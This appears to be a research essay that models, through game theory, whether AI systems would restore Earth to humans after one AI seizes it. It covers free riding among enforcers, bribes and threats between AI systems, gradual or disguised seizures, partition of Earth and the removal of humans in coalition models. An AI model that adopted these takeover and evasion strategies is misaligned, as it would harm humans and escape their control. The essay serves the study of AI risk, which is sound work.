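direct stake + power stake + precedent stake > its cost of enforcing + the share of Earth it forgoes.

The cost is the amount this one enforcer spends, however the group divides the total. The share of Earth is what the enforcer could have received in a partition, and is zero if nobody offers one. In the running example, the cost is 0.4 units and an equal share of Earth is 0.2 units, so the three stakes must add up to more than 0.6 units, or 3% of what the enforcer owns.

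If partition is an option, the power stake mostly drops out of the sum, because an equal partition leaves system A no stronger than the others and so removes the threat as well as restoration does. The direct and precedent stakes must then make up the whole 0.6 units.

A system's direct stake can be large enough to keep it from robbing humans but much too small to make it defend them. Most people wouldn't steal a stranger's bicycle, but few would fight a thief to get it back. The gap between the stake needed for restraint and the stake needed for defense is very wide once Earth is a tiny part of the economy. Suppose five AI systems hold 200 million units each and Earth is still worth one. System B cares about humans enough to value their keeping Earth at two units, so it won't take Earth, because it would lose two units to gain one. If system A takes Earth, B would have to spend 2% of its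 holdings, or 4 million units, to remove A. That is two million times the value B places on humans keeping Earth, so its concern for them wouldn't be enough to make it fight.

The stronger motives that Redwood Research describes wouldn't be enough either, unless they were well above its threshold of one part in a thousand of an AI's holdings. For B, that threshold is 200,000 units, a twentieth of what it would lose in the fight. Redwood's estimates therefore give some reason to hope that a typical AI would leave Earth alone, but very little reason to expect it would go to war for humans.

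The gap depends on Earth being worth little to each system and fighting using up a lot of its resources. In the original running example, where each system holds 20 units, B would give up one unit by leaving Earth alone and only 0.4 by helping to restore it, so a system that cared enough to leave Earth alone would also care enough to defend it.

### Early and late seizures

Earth's value to AI systems would change enormously as they spread into space, so the timing of the defector's strike matters a great deal. In the early version of the running example, nearly all industry is still on Earth. Humans own most of it but can't defend it, so Earth is worth 50 units and each of the five AI systems holds 10. In the late version, described above, Earth is worth about a billionth of the total. The last two rows leave out the resources that enforcement would use up.

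| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI system's holdings | 10 units | 200 million units |
| Value of Earth | 50 units | 1 unit |
| Defector's gain, compared with what it had | five times | five billionths |
| Each system's gain from an equal partition | doubles its holdings | one billionth |
| Added risk of losing everything that would make partition a bad deal | over 50% | one in a billion |
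| Chance of restoration that would deter a seizure | 83%, if the defector also loses all its other property | 0.5%, if it also loses a millionth of its other property |

In the early case, A has 60 units after the seizure and the other four have 40 between them. By this count, A is stronger than the other four combined, so they have to act before A can put Earth's industry to use.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, considers how a country with a temporary lead might seize the resources of the solar system and never lose that lead. *How to make the future better* raises the same possibility for a company. An AI system that defected and took Earth early could try the same thing.

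How much the other AI systems would lose depends on how competitors divide space. If each gets a share in proportion to its economy, B still gets the tenth it would have had anyway, and its power stake is modest. If the leader can take nearly everything, B could lose almost all it would ever have owned. Forethought doesn't settle which is more likely, but considers it plausible that the leader could take more than its proportional share.

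Small delays also matter most in an early race. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology. At that rate, a system that held back for a month to spare humans would be about 6% smaller than a rival that didn't. If the doubling time fell to a month, it would be half the rival's size. The delay would hardly affect how much the AI systems get in total, but it could decide which of them gets it. Similarly, *On Eating the Sun* argues that agents competing without coordination have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly, because machines and technology give them an advantage. A system willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans may still be unwilling to risk losing a race for them.

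So enforcers would probably oppose an early seizure, but they might not give Earth back. A partition would leave B with 20 units, while restoration would leave it with fewer than 10. If B cared only about its own holdings, it would choose restoration only if partition gave it a more than even chance of losing everything later. Punishment would also be a poor deterrent. Even if A expected to lose all its other property when it failed, the chance of restoration would have to be 83% to keep it from trying.

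In the late case, by contrast, A's extra unit makes it no more dangerous, and the others have almost nothing to gain by keeping Earth for themselves. The direct stake may be just as large as before, because an AI that cares about humans need not care less when it gets richer. For an AI that doesn't care about humans, only the precedent stake could still matter, because it depends on how much the enforcer owns rather than on Earth's value. If leaving A alone raised B's chance of losing everything by one in ten million, B's expected loss would be 20 units, or twenty times the value of Earth. But B might not see such a small theft as a threat to its own property.

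A would gain so little from Earth that a late seizure is also much easier to deter. If restoration meant losing Earth and just a millionth of its other property, a 0.5% chance of restoration would be enough to make A expect a net loss. Punishment without restoration could work too. A's gain would be only five billionths of its holdings, so the others might outweigh it by refusing to trade with A for a short time. They wouldn't need to threaten a war, and a threat to spend 4 million units over one unit of somebody else's property would be hard to believe.

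Deterring a late seizure would probably be easier than reversing one. Any quarrel between powerful AI systems carries some risk of a wider war, even if the quarrel is over something small, and the small stakes don't reduce that risk. If there is one chance in a million of a war that would cost each side a tenth of its holdings, each side's expected loss is 20 units. A has to consider this risk before the seizure, because A would be starting the quarrel, but once A is settled on Earth, the others have to consider it, because they would be challenging A.

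Small penalties would also fail to deter a defector that wanted Earth for its own sake. Humans feature heavily in the training of AI systems, and Redwood Research thinks it unlikely but possible that a system would end up actively wanting to kill them or change them beyond recognition. It estimates that such motives add an 8% chance of mass deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. Such a system would accept a penalty of a millionth of its wealth, and probably much more.

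The enforcers may not bother to act against a more ordinary defector. Redwood Research observes that human organizations almost never do a good job of pursuing goals that take very few resources and matter very little to them. It thinks AI systems might do better, but protecting Earth would be that kind of goal for most of them.

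## Models of free riding on enforcement

Suppose that systems B, C, D and E would all rather return Earth to humans than leave it with A, and ignore for now the chance that they would prefer to divide it among themselves. Restoration could still fail, because each would rather let the others remove A. The likelihood of failure depends largely on how many enforcers it takes to remove A and how evenly they share the stakes.

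### When one enforcer is enough

In the easiest case, A gives Earth back as soon as any one enforcer confronts it. Each enforcer gains *b* from the restoration, and one that confronts A loses *c*, perhaps because A retaliates. If *c* is less than *b*, a lone enforcer would act. When there are several, each hopes that another will act, and if two act at once, one of them loses *c* unnecessarily. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) connected this problem with the diffusion of responsibility among bystanders, who may all leave an emergency to each other.

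The enforcers have no problem if they can settle on one of their number to act. But suppose they are alike, choose at the same moment and can't agree on who should go. The only stable pattern that treats them all the same is for each to act with a certain probability, which follows in four steps (^ means "to the power of"):

1. An enforcer that acts ends up with *b* − *c*, whatever the others do.
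2. Let *q* be the chance that any one of the *N* enforcers stands aside. An enforcer that stands aside gets *b* unless all *N* − 1 others stand aside too, so it can expect *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)).
3. If acting were the better choice, everyone would act, and then each would do better to stand aside. If standing aside were better, nobody would act, and then each would do better to act. So the two choices must be worth the same, which means that *q*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*.
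4. Therefore *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)), and the chance that all *N* stand aside is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

If restoration is worth one unit to each enforcer and confronting A costs half a unit, *c*/*b* is 0.5.

| Number of enforcers | Chance that a given enforcer acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 40% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 49% |

Adding enforcers makes a rescue less likely. For any one enforcer, the chance that all the others stand aside has to be 50%, however many there are. If that enforcer also stands aside, as it almost always does in a large group, nobody acts.

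The cost matters much more than the number of enforcers. At a cost of only 0.05 units, the chance that nobody confronts A is about 2% with four enforcers and 5% with fifty. On average, each enforcer gets *b* − *c*, the same as if it had always acted itself, so none gains by leaving the job to others.

Real groups often avoid the gamble. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the model to animals that give the alarm when they see a predator. Florida scrub jays take turns keeping watch, and the task falls to helpers that aren't breeding. If one member would lose less than the rest by acting, it will be the first to volunteer. Among AI systems, that might be the one that trades least with A or has the best defenses. But once the others expect the enforcer with the least to lose to act, each has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose.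 Enforcers that can watch each other may also wait to see who acts first, which gives A time to strengthen its position.

Archetti also considers groups whose members are relatives. The same mathematics applies to AI systems that care slightly about one another, perhaps because similar training gave them similar goals. If each enforcer gives another's gain a tenth of the weight it gives its own, the chance that nobody acts falls from 40% to 28% with four enforcers, and from 49% to 8% with fifty. In the larger group, an enforcer that acts helps 49 others, so even a little concern for each of them adds up. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) suggests that large groups may also contain a few members who want to be the one that acts.

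The basic model probably overstates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that acting costs an enforcer the same however many others act. A defector that retaliates would do less damage to each of three opponents than to one. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) lets the cost to each volunteer fall steeply as others join. If the cost is 0.5 units for a lone volunteer and halves with each additional one, the chance that none of the four enforcers acts falls from 40% to 19%. If the initial cost is low enough, larger groups are more likely to succeed than smaller ones, although each member is still less likely to act.

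### When it takes several

In the running example, it takes at least two enforcers to be confident of beating A. An enforcer's decision matters only if exactly one of the other three joins. If none joins, it fights alone and loses, and if two or more join, they win without it. If each of the others joins independently with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one does is 3*p*(1 − *p*)², which is at most about 44%.

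If an enforcer would lose half as much by fighting as it would gain from restoration, joining isn't worth the risk however willing the others are, so nobody joins without an agreement. If it would lose only 30% as much, the enforcers can settle into a pattern in which each joins about 59% of the time, and they fail about 19% of the time. They can also settle into one where nobody joins, because joining alone achieves nothing. Archetti, who extended the model to groups that need several volunteers, similarly found that a small change in how much a volunteer loses can make a drastic difference to whether the group succeeds.

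An agreement that names B and C helps because each knows the project fails without its contribution, so neither gains by backing out. The hard part is deciding which enforcers to name.

Repeated dealings can also discourage free riding. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (Amir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies players who face the same problem repeatedly and stop cooperating for good once somebody fails to do their part. Sufficiently patient players can keep up any efficient arrangement. They need the most patience when two volunteers share the burden, and less as more join, so the paper concludes that it is best for everyone to volunteer. AI systems that expected to deal with many thefts might therefore do better to respond all together than to send the minimum. But A can take the whole of Earth only once, so the threat to stop cooperating afterward works only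 if the enforcers need each other's help with something else.

### When one enforcer has more at stake

Sometimes no enforcer has enough at stake to act, even though together they would gain a great deal. Suppose there are four enforcers, restoration is worth one unit to each, and each force sent to Earth costs 0.5 units. The first force gives a 40% chance of restoration, the second adds 20 percentage points, and the third adds 10. The first force is worth 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the enforcer that sends it, which is less than it costs, so nobody sends it.

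Lecture slides on alliances from the University of Warwick describe the two-country version of this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does, though both would do better if they shared the cost. The dilemma disappears if one country's benefit is greater than the whole cost.

System B might be in that position because it cares about humans or has more property to lose if seizures spread. Suppose restoration is worth three units to B and still one unit to each of the others.

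| Force, at a cost of 0.5 units | Worth to B | Worth to each of C, D and E | Worth to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

B sends the first two forces by itself, which raises humans' chance of getting Earth back from zero to 60%. B supplies all the resources, though the other three receive half of the benefit. B also stops too early. A third force would be worth more to the group than the resources it requires, but not to B, and the others have even less reason to send it.

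Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, reached both results with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defense more. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much as it wants, Little Atlantis has more defense than it would have bought alone, so it buys nothing. The result is less extreme if spending on defense leaves Big Atlantis short of money for other things, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser found that members of NATO, the Western military alliance, tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defense if they had larger economies, and therefore doubted that moral appeals would get the smaller allies to pay more.

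Britain didn't reduce its own effort during the Second World War, even though it got more protection from the United States every year as its ally mobilized. Olson and Zeckhauser think the tendency to leave the effort to others may vanish when a country is in great danger. AI systems might behave like Britain if they saw the loss of Earth as the start of a war against all of them, but would probably behave more like Little Atlantis if they saw it as a small theft.

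Members also contribute more when they get something for themselves. When Portugal raised troops to hold on to Angola, it also added to NATO's strength. This led Olson and Zeckhauser to conclude that some distrust within an alliance can make it stronger, because allies that fear each other keep larger armies. Enforcers could create a private reward by dividing some of A's other property among those that fought. If they took two units from A and the fighting used up 1.6, the participants would profit even if they cared nothing about Earth. But an enforcer that fights for property may be reluctant to give Earth back.

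Sharing the cost of each force would solve the problem of stopping too early. If B paid half the cost of the third force and C, D and E paid a twelfth of a unit each, all four would gain. But they would need a way to make C, D and E pay.

The weakest AI systems have the most reason to fear being next, but the strongest may have more to lose overall unless they feel completely safe. If a seizure raised the risk of losing everything by one percentage point for a system with 35 units and by five points for a system with 5, the stronger system's expected loss would be 0.35 units and the weaker system's would be 0.25.

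### Making everyone help

An obvious way to get C, D and E to contribute is to punish them if they don't. But this invites second-order free riding, because cooperators who never punish can exploit those who bear the burden of punishing (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) notes that models of how punishment evolves have had particular trouble explaining it in large groups. A group of five AI systems would at least avoid the difficulty that comes with size.

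One proposed solution is to punish those who don't punish. Suppose that helping to remove A costs 0.4 units, and that anyone who doesn't help is fined 0.5 units by the others. If C doesn't help, D may still be tempted not to fine C, because fining C might cost D 0.05 units in lost trade. The rule therefore has to punish failing to fine in the same way as failing to help, so that D would risk 0.5 units to save 0.05. The same rule applies to anyone who doesn't fine D, and so on without end. Like any joint commitment, this works only once everyone expects the others to comply.

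However, punishment can sustain almost any rule, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) say in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Once the penalty for breaking a rule is greater than the burden of following it, everyone follows it, whether or not it benefits anyone.

AI systems could use the same method to enforce the rule that nobody interferes when one of them robs humans. B would then be fined for sending its two forces. Sending them gives B an expected gain of 1.8 units at a cost of one, so a fine of just over 0.8 units would deter even B. Punishment therefore strengthens whichever rule already exists, and humans benefit only if that rule protects them.

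A penalty that is easier to impose is to stop helping those who didn't help. Suppose the AI systems regularly aid each other after accidents. If C stays out of the fight over Earth, the others can refuse to aid C the next time it is in trouble. Refusing saves them resources, so none of them is tempted to skip the punishment. But they have to know who stayed out, and to distinguish a system that refuses aid as a punishment from one that is merely selfish. Refusing to trade with C is less reliable because both sides lose by it, and each of C's partners would gain by secretly trading with it. Neither penalty would deter a system that could manage without aid or trade.

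The enforcers could also make their promises conditional. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which members of a group punish cheaters collectively. If B, C, D and E each promise to fight only if all four do, none can end up fighting alone, and none can leave the work to the rest, because one refusal cancels the project. If each would give up 0.4 units to fight and gain one unit from the result, refusing would leave C 0.6 units worse off. AI systems that could inspect each other might find such promises easier to trust than humans do. But C may still refuse, guessing that the other three would go ahead anyway because they would still gain after giving up about 0.53 units each.

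A fund paid in advance avoids much of this, because nobody has to find the money after the crime. The systems can also spot and penalize those who don't pay while the sums are still small and before A has taken anything. In the running example, a fund that only repaid the enforcers' losses would need 1.6 units, or 0.32 from each of the five systems. A would also contribute, so it would fund part of its own removal.

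A fund that had to defeat A by itself would be far larger. Each system would have to contribute more than 3.5 of its 20 units, and whoever controlled the fund would be stronger than any single system and could itself try to take Earth. The smaller fund is safer, but it works only if some system is willing to fight if its losses are repaid. The members would also have to include human property in the fund's purpose when they set it up, and systems that wanted protection only from each other could leave it out.

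### Agreeing on what counts as a seizure

All these solutions require the enforcers to recognize a violation. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, model how a group can do this without a government. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can profit by cheating them. The buyers can punish the seller only by boycotting, and only a boycott by both hurts the seller enough to stop the cheating. Each buyer has their own idea of what counts as cheating and can't see the other's.

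Hadfield and Weingast model two buyers who can punish a seller by boycotting it. A buyer loses something by boycotting, so neither wants to start alone. Both can see what the seller did, but neither knows whether the other objects to it. The model's solution is a public institution, such as a court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, that labels acts as breaches or not. Each buyer will join a boycott over a wrong done to the other, as long as the labels match its own view often enough. The labels must be public, clear and stable, and the buyers must be able to predict how the institution will treat new cases.

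The enforcers are in much the same position as the buyers. Suppose it takes both B and C to remove A. If both act, each gains 0.6 units, and if only one does, it loses 0.8. B should therefore act only if it thinks the chance that C will join is above 57%. If both are certain that A has broken the agreement, but each thinks there is only an even chance that the other agrees, neither acts. This is why Hadfield and Weingast think a legal order can work only when there is very little doubt. B has to be sure that A broke the agreement, that C is sure of it too, and that C expects B to act.

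Hadfield and Weingast assume that the buyers can't talk to each other. AI systems could ask each other, which would clear up an honest misunderstanding but help less with an enforcer that was looking for an excuse. If A's guilt is in doubt, C can say that it needs more evidence, and nobody can easily tell whether C is being cautious or free riding.

A clever defector would therefore create doubt about whether it had violated the reserve. It might buy a coastline from a government it had bribed, or move into a region after a disaster and never leave. It might persuade the inhabitants to invite it in, so that the enforcers would argue about whether they had really consented.

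A could also take Earth in small pieces. Suppose each enforcer would gain one unit from restoring the whole planet and lose 0.4 units in the fight. If A takes 1% of the land, each enforcer would gain only 0.01 units from restoring it. Even if each lost only a twentieth as much as in a fight over the whole planet, that would be 0.02 units, so they let A keep the land. After a hundred such steps, A has everything. The enforcers would do better to treat the first piece as the start of a hundred, but they would all have to see it that way at the same time.

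A simple rule would be harder for the defector to evade. "No AI system may own land on Earth" is easier to apply than "no AI system may acquire land unfairly", because even a single building would be a violation. But the simple rule conflicts with protecting humans through mixed ownership, which would give the defector legitimate reasons to be on Earth and make a gradual takeover harder to recognize.

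The enforcers could also name a judge in advance to declare violations. Humans might do this, since it takes no military strength. But the enforcers would follow a human judge only if the rulings were clear and predictable and suited them reasonably well, and A could try to deceive or corrupt the judge.

### Whom the law has to protect

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the law has to serve both buyers, because the boycott fails unless both take part. They add in a footnote that the law has to serve only those who are essential to enforcing it. It would therefore not have to serve humans, who are assumed to contribute nothing to enforcement.

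*The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on why some legal systems last, gives historical examples such as ancient Athens, where the law had to treat poor male citizens as equals because keeping the elite in check took their numbers and weapons. Women, slaves and resident foreigners weren't needed for that and didn't get equal rights. Such exclusions can end when the balance of power changes. If a king becomes too strong for the nobles to resist alone, the nobles may need the support of merchants and may have to offer them legal protection to get it. Humans could gain in the same way if A grew so strong that the enforcers needed even human help, for instance to sabotage A's factories on Earth.

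The same chapter suggests a more hopeful possibility. People often uphold laws they dislike because they can't abandon one part of a legal system without weakening the parts they need. This lets groups trade, each accepting rules that matter little to it but a lot to another group. If B cared strongly about humans, it could make protection for Earth a condition of helping to defend everyone else's property. C, D and E might agree, since they value Earth little and B's 20 units of support a lot. The protection would then depend on B's importance to the others and be only as secure as B's ability to make them regret dropping it.

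## Models of sharing out Earth instead of restoring it

Suppose now that B, C, D and E don't all want Earth returned to humans. Some may not care about humans at all, and any of them could use part of the planet.

### What restoration has to beat

If A resists slightly less than before, restoration uses 0.3 of each enforcer's initial 20 units instead of 0.4.

| Outcome | What each enforcer ends up with |
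|---|---|
| Drive A out and return Earth to humans | 19.7 |
| Drive A out and divide Earth among the four enforcers | 19.95 |
| Let A keep all of Earth | 20 |
| Divide Earth equally among all five systems | 20.2 |

Measured by holdings alone, restoration is the worst of the four options and an equal partition is the best, with a gap of 0.5 units between them. An equal partition removes the power stake, so an enforcer's direct and precedent stakes have to exceed that gap for it to prefer restoration. An enforcer that doesn't care about humans would have to believe that partition adds more than 2.5 percentage points to its risk of losing everything.

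A could probably succeed while offering much less than equal shares. Any two enforcers can beat it, so it needs three of them to stand aside. Suppose it offers B, C and D 0.05 units each and keeps the other 0.85. The three could hold out together for 0.2 each, but any one that refuses risks A making the offer to E instead. If they accept, E has 20 units against A's 20.85 and can't do much alone. A would presumably leave out whichever enforcer cares most about humans, since that one would demand the largest share to stand aside.

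### A ruler who buys consent

Human rulers use the same method. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defense of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect rights when doing so is in their own interest, which depends on whether citizens would resist together. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to Weingast's game. A ruler faces two groups of subjects and can rob either or both. If he robs one group, it loses 6 units. Half of that is destroyed, and the ruler gets the other 3 units and gives 1 of them to the second group so that it won't resist. The robbery fails only if both groups resist, and a group that resists loses something whether or not the robbery fails.

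If the game is played only once, the bribed group does best by keeping its unit and staying quiet. The robbed group expects this, so it doesn't resist either. A promise of help from the bribed group wouldn't change anything, because both groups know the bribed group would do better by breaking it.

Weingast's remedy depends on the game repeating. Each group resists every robbery as long as the other has always done the same, and stops resisting for good once the other fails to. The ruler leaves both groups alone as long as they stick to this, and robs both forever if either gives in. If a group loses 1 unit by resisting, a bribed group that stays quiet is 2 units better off in that round, because it keeps the bribe and avoids that loss, but it then loses 6 units in every later round. Cason and Mui calculate that resisting is the better choice if a group values a unit in the next round at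 more than a quarter of a unit now, which requires only a little patience.

Repetition supports lasting robbery just as well. If everyone expects the ruler to rob the same group in every round while the other group stays quiet, nobody can gain by behaving differently. Cason and Mui add that the ruler can use the future as a threat, which Weingast left out. He can keep robbing the first group as long as the second accepts its bribe, and turn on the second if it ever helps the first. A group that wants the robbery to fail may then stay quiet to protect itself.

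When we apply the game to Earth, A is the ruler, humans are the robbed group and the enforcers are the bribed group. In the game, the bribed group needs the robbed group's help to win, and hopes for its help again when their positions are reversed. Humans can't resist, so they can't help in either case. B has to get help from C, D or E, none of which A has robbed.

The remedy could still work among the enforcers. Each would help restore Earth because the others would otherwise refuse to help defend its property against A. But the enforcers could instead promise to defend only one another, which would give them the same security and leave each 0.5 units richer.

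The ruler's threat carries over to AI systems more easily than the remedy does. A could warn B that if B sends forces to Earth, A will take B's 20 units next and share them with C, D and E. That is a far bigger bribe than anything A can offer from Earth. If B believes the others would accept it, the risk of being next gives B a reason not to defend humans.

An enforcer that cares about humans also has to guess what the others care about. Cason and Mui analyze a version in which some people dislike robbery enough to resist it even when doing so leaves them worse off, but nobody knows who they are. Someone who speaks up too early may get no help and become the next victim. Private messages reduce this risk. A bribed group that plans to resist can tell the other group, which resists only if it gets the message. The ruler can't punish a message he hasn't heard. AI systems that cared about humans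 could find each other in the same way before any of them moved against A, if there were enough of them.

### Who would be next

The precedent stake assumes that robbing one owner makes the others less safe. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) contains a model that can test this assumption. It describes a group, such as a junta, whose members can get rid of one another and cannot make binding promises.

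Each member has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, any coalition with more than half of the power still in play can remove everyone else, and the survivors can then do the same again. Members want first to survive, and then for the final coalition to have as little total power as possible, because each survivor's share is proportional to its own power. A coalition is stable if no smaller coalition within it is both strong enough to take over and stable itself. The outcome is the stable coalition with the least total power among those that can win. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays.

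Suppose three AI systems, Three, Four and Five, are named for their units of power. The total is 12, so a coalition needs more than 6 to take over. No system has that much alone, but any two do together. No pair is stable, however, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and would remove the weaker one. If Four helped Five remove Three, Five would then remove Four. Four therefore leaves Three alone, and all three survive.

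This protection for the weak does not extend to humans if they are added with a power of 0.1. A coalition needs more than 6.05 units to take over, and the three AI systems together have 12. Their coalition is also stable, as before. No coalition of humans and only some of the AI systems would last, because one member would always outweigh the rest. The three systems therefore remove the humans and stop there. Three is as safe afterward as it was before, because Four still needs it as a counterweight to Five, regardless of how anyone treated the humans.

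In this model, removing a member endangers the others only if that member was helping to balance the others' power. A trio is stable when its strongest member has less power than the other two combined, so humans alongside two AI systems need more power than the gap between those systems. Humans with a power of 0.1 would be safe between systems with powers of 4 and 4.05, but only until the stronger system reached 4.1.

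Humans with a power of 2 would do much better. They could join Three and Four in a coalition of 9, more than half of the total of 14. That coalition is stable, and it has less power than the trio of AI systems, so its members would choose it and remove Five. Three and Four would want humans as partners because humans would be strong enough to be useful but too weak to claim much. The human reserve would then be fairly safe, but the defector problem assumes that humans are much weaker.

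In the model, AI systems can also remove one another. Suppose the five systems of the running example have slightly different powers, from 18 to 22. The three weakest have 57 units out of 100 and form a stable trio, so they remove the two strongest. The systems would have good reason to fear one another, but that would be true even if humans had never existed. The model assumes that removing a rival does the attackers no harm, whereas real AI systems might hold back because attacking a rival with 22 units could be ruinous. Humans would not have this protection, because they would be easy to remove.

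Graded abilities matter more if power changes. If Three becomes obsolete and its power falls to 0.5, Five outweighs Three and Four together and can remove them both. Four therefore has a reason to keep Three strong, and both have a reason to act against Five while they still can. But if they removed Five, Four would immediately have the power to remove Three, so Three won't help unless Four can bind itself not to do so.

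New systems could also upset the balance. If a newcomer with a power of 10 joined Three, Four and Five, the three older systems would have a majority and would remove it. A newcomer with a power of 13 could remove all three. Older systems might therefore survive many small improvements in newcomers but be removed after one large jump.

As Assadi argues, systems that foresee such a decline might well want a rule that protects anyone who falls behind. A model with fixed powers can't rule that out, but it shows that a hierarchy of stronger and weaker systems is not enough to produce such a rule. The weaker systems need to want it while they still have enough power to bargain for it, and need a reason to believe that stronger systems will honor it later.

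### When partition fails

A partition among AI systems also depends on promises, so it can break down for some of the same reasons. Analyses of such bargains usually start from the fact that fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. Goldstein uses this idea in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to study a possible war between AI and humans, but it applies equally to two AI systems. If B has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth one unit and fighting would destroy a fifth of it, fighting is worth 0.56 units to B and 0.24 to its opponent. Any division that gives each side more than that is better for both than fighting.

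The two sides have to roughly agree on who would win. If B and C each think they have a 60% chance, and a fight would destroy only a tenth of the prize, each will demand at least 0.54 units, and no division can satisfy them both. Goldstein expects such disagreements between AI and humans because AI abilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new and there would be no record of earlier wars. AI systems might judge each other better than humans judge them, but they too would lack a record of past wars, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

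If Earth couldn't be divided, perhaps because its industry worked only as a whole, that alone wouldn't force the AI systems to fight over it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that two states with an even chance of winning an indivisible territory could toss a coin for it instead. Each would have the same chance as in a war, and nothing would be destroyed. This can fail because the loser may refuse to accept the result. In the late version of the running example, where Earth is a billionth of the economy, five AI systems could probably draw lots for it without much trouble. In the early version, where Earth is worth half of everything, the winner would be stronger than all the others combined, so the losers would have a strong reason to attack before it took possession.

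A fair division may not remain acceptable when power shifts. Suppose B and C share the output of a territory, worth one unit a year. Either could fight for all of it, but fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of the output. Today each has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting would give each an average of 0.4 units a year, less than the 0.5 each gets from an even split.

Now suppose that C's chance will rise to 90% next year. C could then expect 0.72 units a year from a war and won't settle for less, so B can count on only 0.28. Even if C offers B the whole output this year to keep the peace, B does better to fight now for 0.4 a year if it expects the territory to stay productive for more than six years. C could promise to take less later, but B has no reason to believe that promise.

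Powell derives a general condition for this. If both sides are very patient, bargaining breaks down when

change in the chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed.

If war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war. If war destroys only a twentieth, a shift of just over 5 points is enough. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. So the fear of ruining Earth in a war makes a partition more stable, if the AI systems have reached one.

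The prospect of ruin helps humans only if it makes a share of Earth worthless to AI systems without making Earth worthless to humans. If A could wreck the mines and factories before leaving, but would spare the towns and farms, each enforcer's share would be worth almost nothing. An enforcer's direct and precedent stakes would then have to exceed 0.3 units instead of 0.5. A defector that threatened to wreck everything would give the enforcers a reason to leave it alone.

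Rapid AI progress makes large shifts in power more likely. Goldstein expects such shifts partly because AI systems could suddenly gain new abilities or improve themselves. He cites research suggesting that sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, because rivals have less time to find allies or adjust their bargain. Dividing Earth could also shift power, since a concession of territory can strengthen the other side and let it demand more. Powell gives the Golan Heights and Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis as examples. In the early version of the running example, two shares of Earth could each be worth 10 units today, but if industry doubles every year in one and every 18 months in the other, they will be worth 80 and 40 units after three years.

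Even if partition fails, the enforcers may not choose restoration. If B can't trust C with half of Earth, B may fight C for it, with humans living on the battlefield. Humans gain only if the rivals agree on a neutral Earth that none of them may use.

AI systems might prefer a neutral Earth to a divided one because of the resources needed to guard their pieces. Powell notes that constantly maintaining enough force to deter an attack can cost a state more than eliminating the threat. Five AI systems with bases on the same planet would have to watch one another closely. Suppose that guarding its piece of Earth takes each system 0.02 units a year more than monitoring a neutral planet. After ten years, this would use up the 0.2 units that the piece is worth, so before any seizure, neutrality would be the better choice for systems that plan more than ten years ahead. After the seizure, each enforcer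 would also have to spend 0.3 units on removing A, so restoring neutrality would be the better choice only for systems that plan more than 25 years ahead.

A neutral Earth would also have an obvious boundary. Goldstein quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought islands make good limits in a war because one more advance on land is only a matter of degree, while crossing the water clearly ends the understanding. The space around Earth could serve the same purpose. Lines between five zones on the surface would be easier to move gradually, although AI systems could use coastlines as boundaries too.

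AI systems could keep Earth neutral without anyone living there. They could agree to keep the planet empty, or to leave it to humans only until someone found a better use for it. But humans would already be there, and leaving them alone would take less effort than removing them. This makes neutrality one of the more plausible routes to restoration among systems that care little about humans. It requires rivals that distrust each other enough to give up their shares but can still agree on a common rule.

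### Binding agreements among AI systems

AI systems may be able to make promises binding in ways humans can't, such as by inspecting each other's code. Each enforcer could then verify that the others will fight if and only if all of them do, so none could hold out hoping the rest would fight without it.

Another method is for the parties to an agreement to jointly design an AI that makes them keep it, which Assadi calls a *treaty bot*. It could hold weapons or control a fund, and punish any party that broke the agreement. The systems could even replace themselves with a single successor that gave weight to all their goals. This would end free riding, because the successor would have no other enforcer to leave the work to, but the original enforcers would no longer exist as separate parties.

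These methods would also remove the main obstacle to partition. In the example of the shifting balance, B fights because it can't trust C to leave it a decent share next year. If a treaty bot could hold both to an even split permanently, each would get 0.5 units a year instead of 0.4 from a war, and both would accept. Four enforcers and a defector could divide Earth in the same way without worrying about how the balance might change.

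Binding agreements would be worse for the precedent stake. If a treaty securely protects every AI system's property, an enforcer can infer nothing about its own fate from what happens to humans. An agreement among AI systems alone would then be enough for their security, so they would have no selfish reason to include humans.

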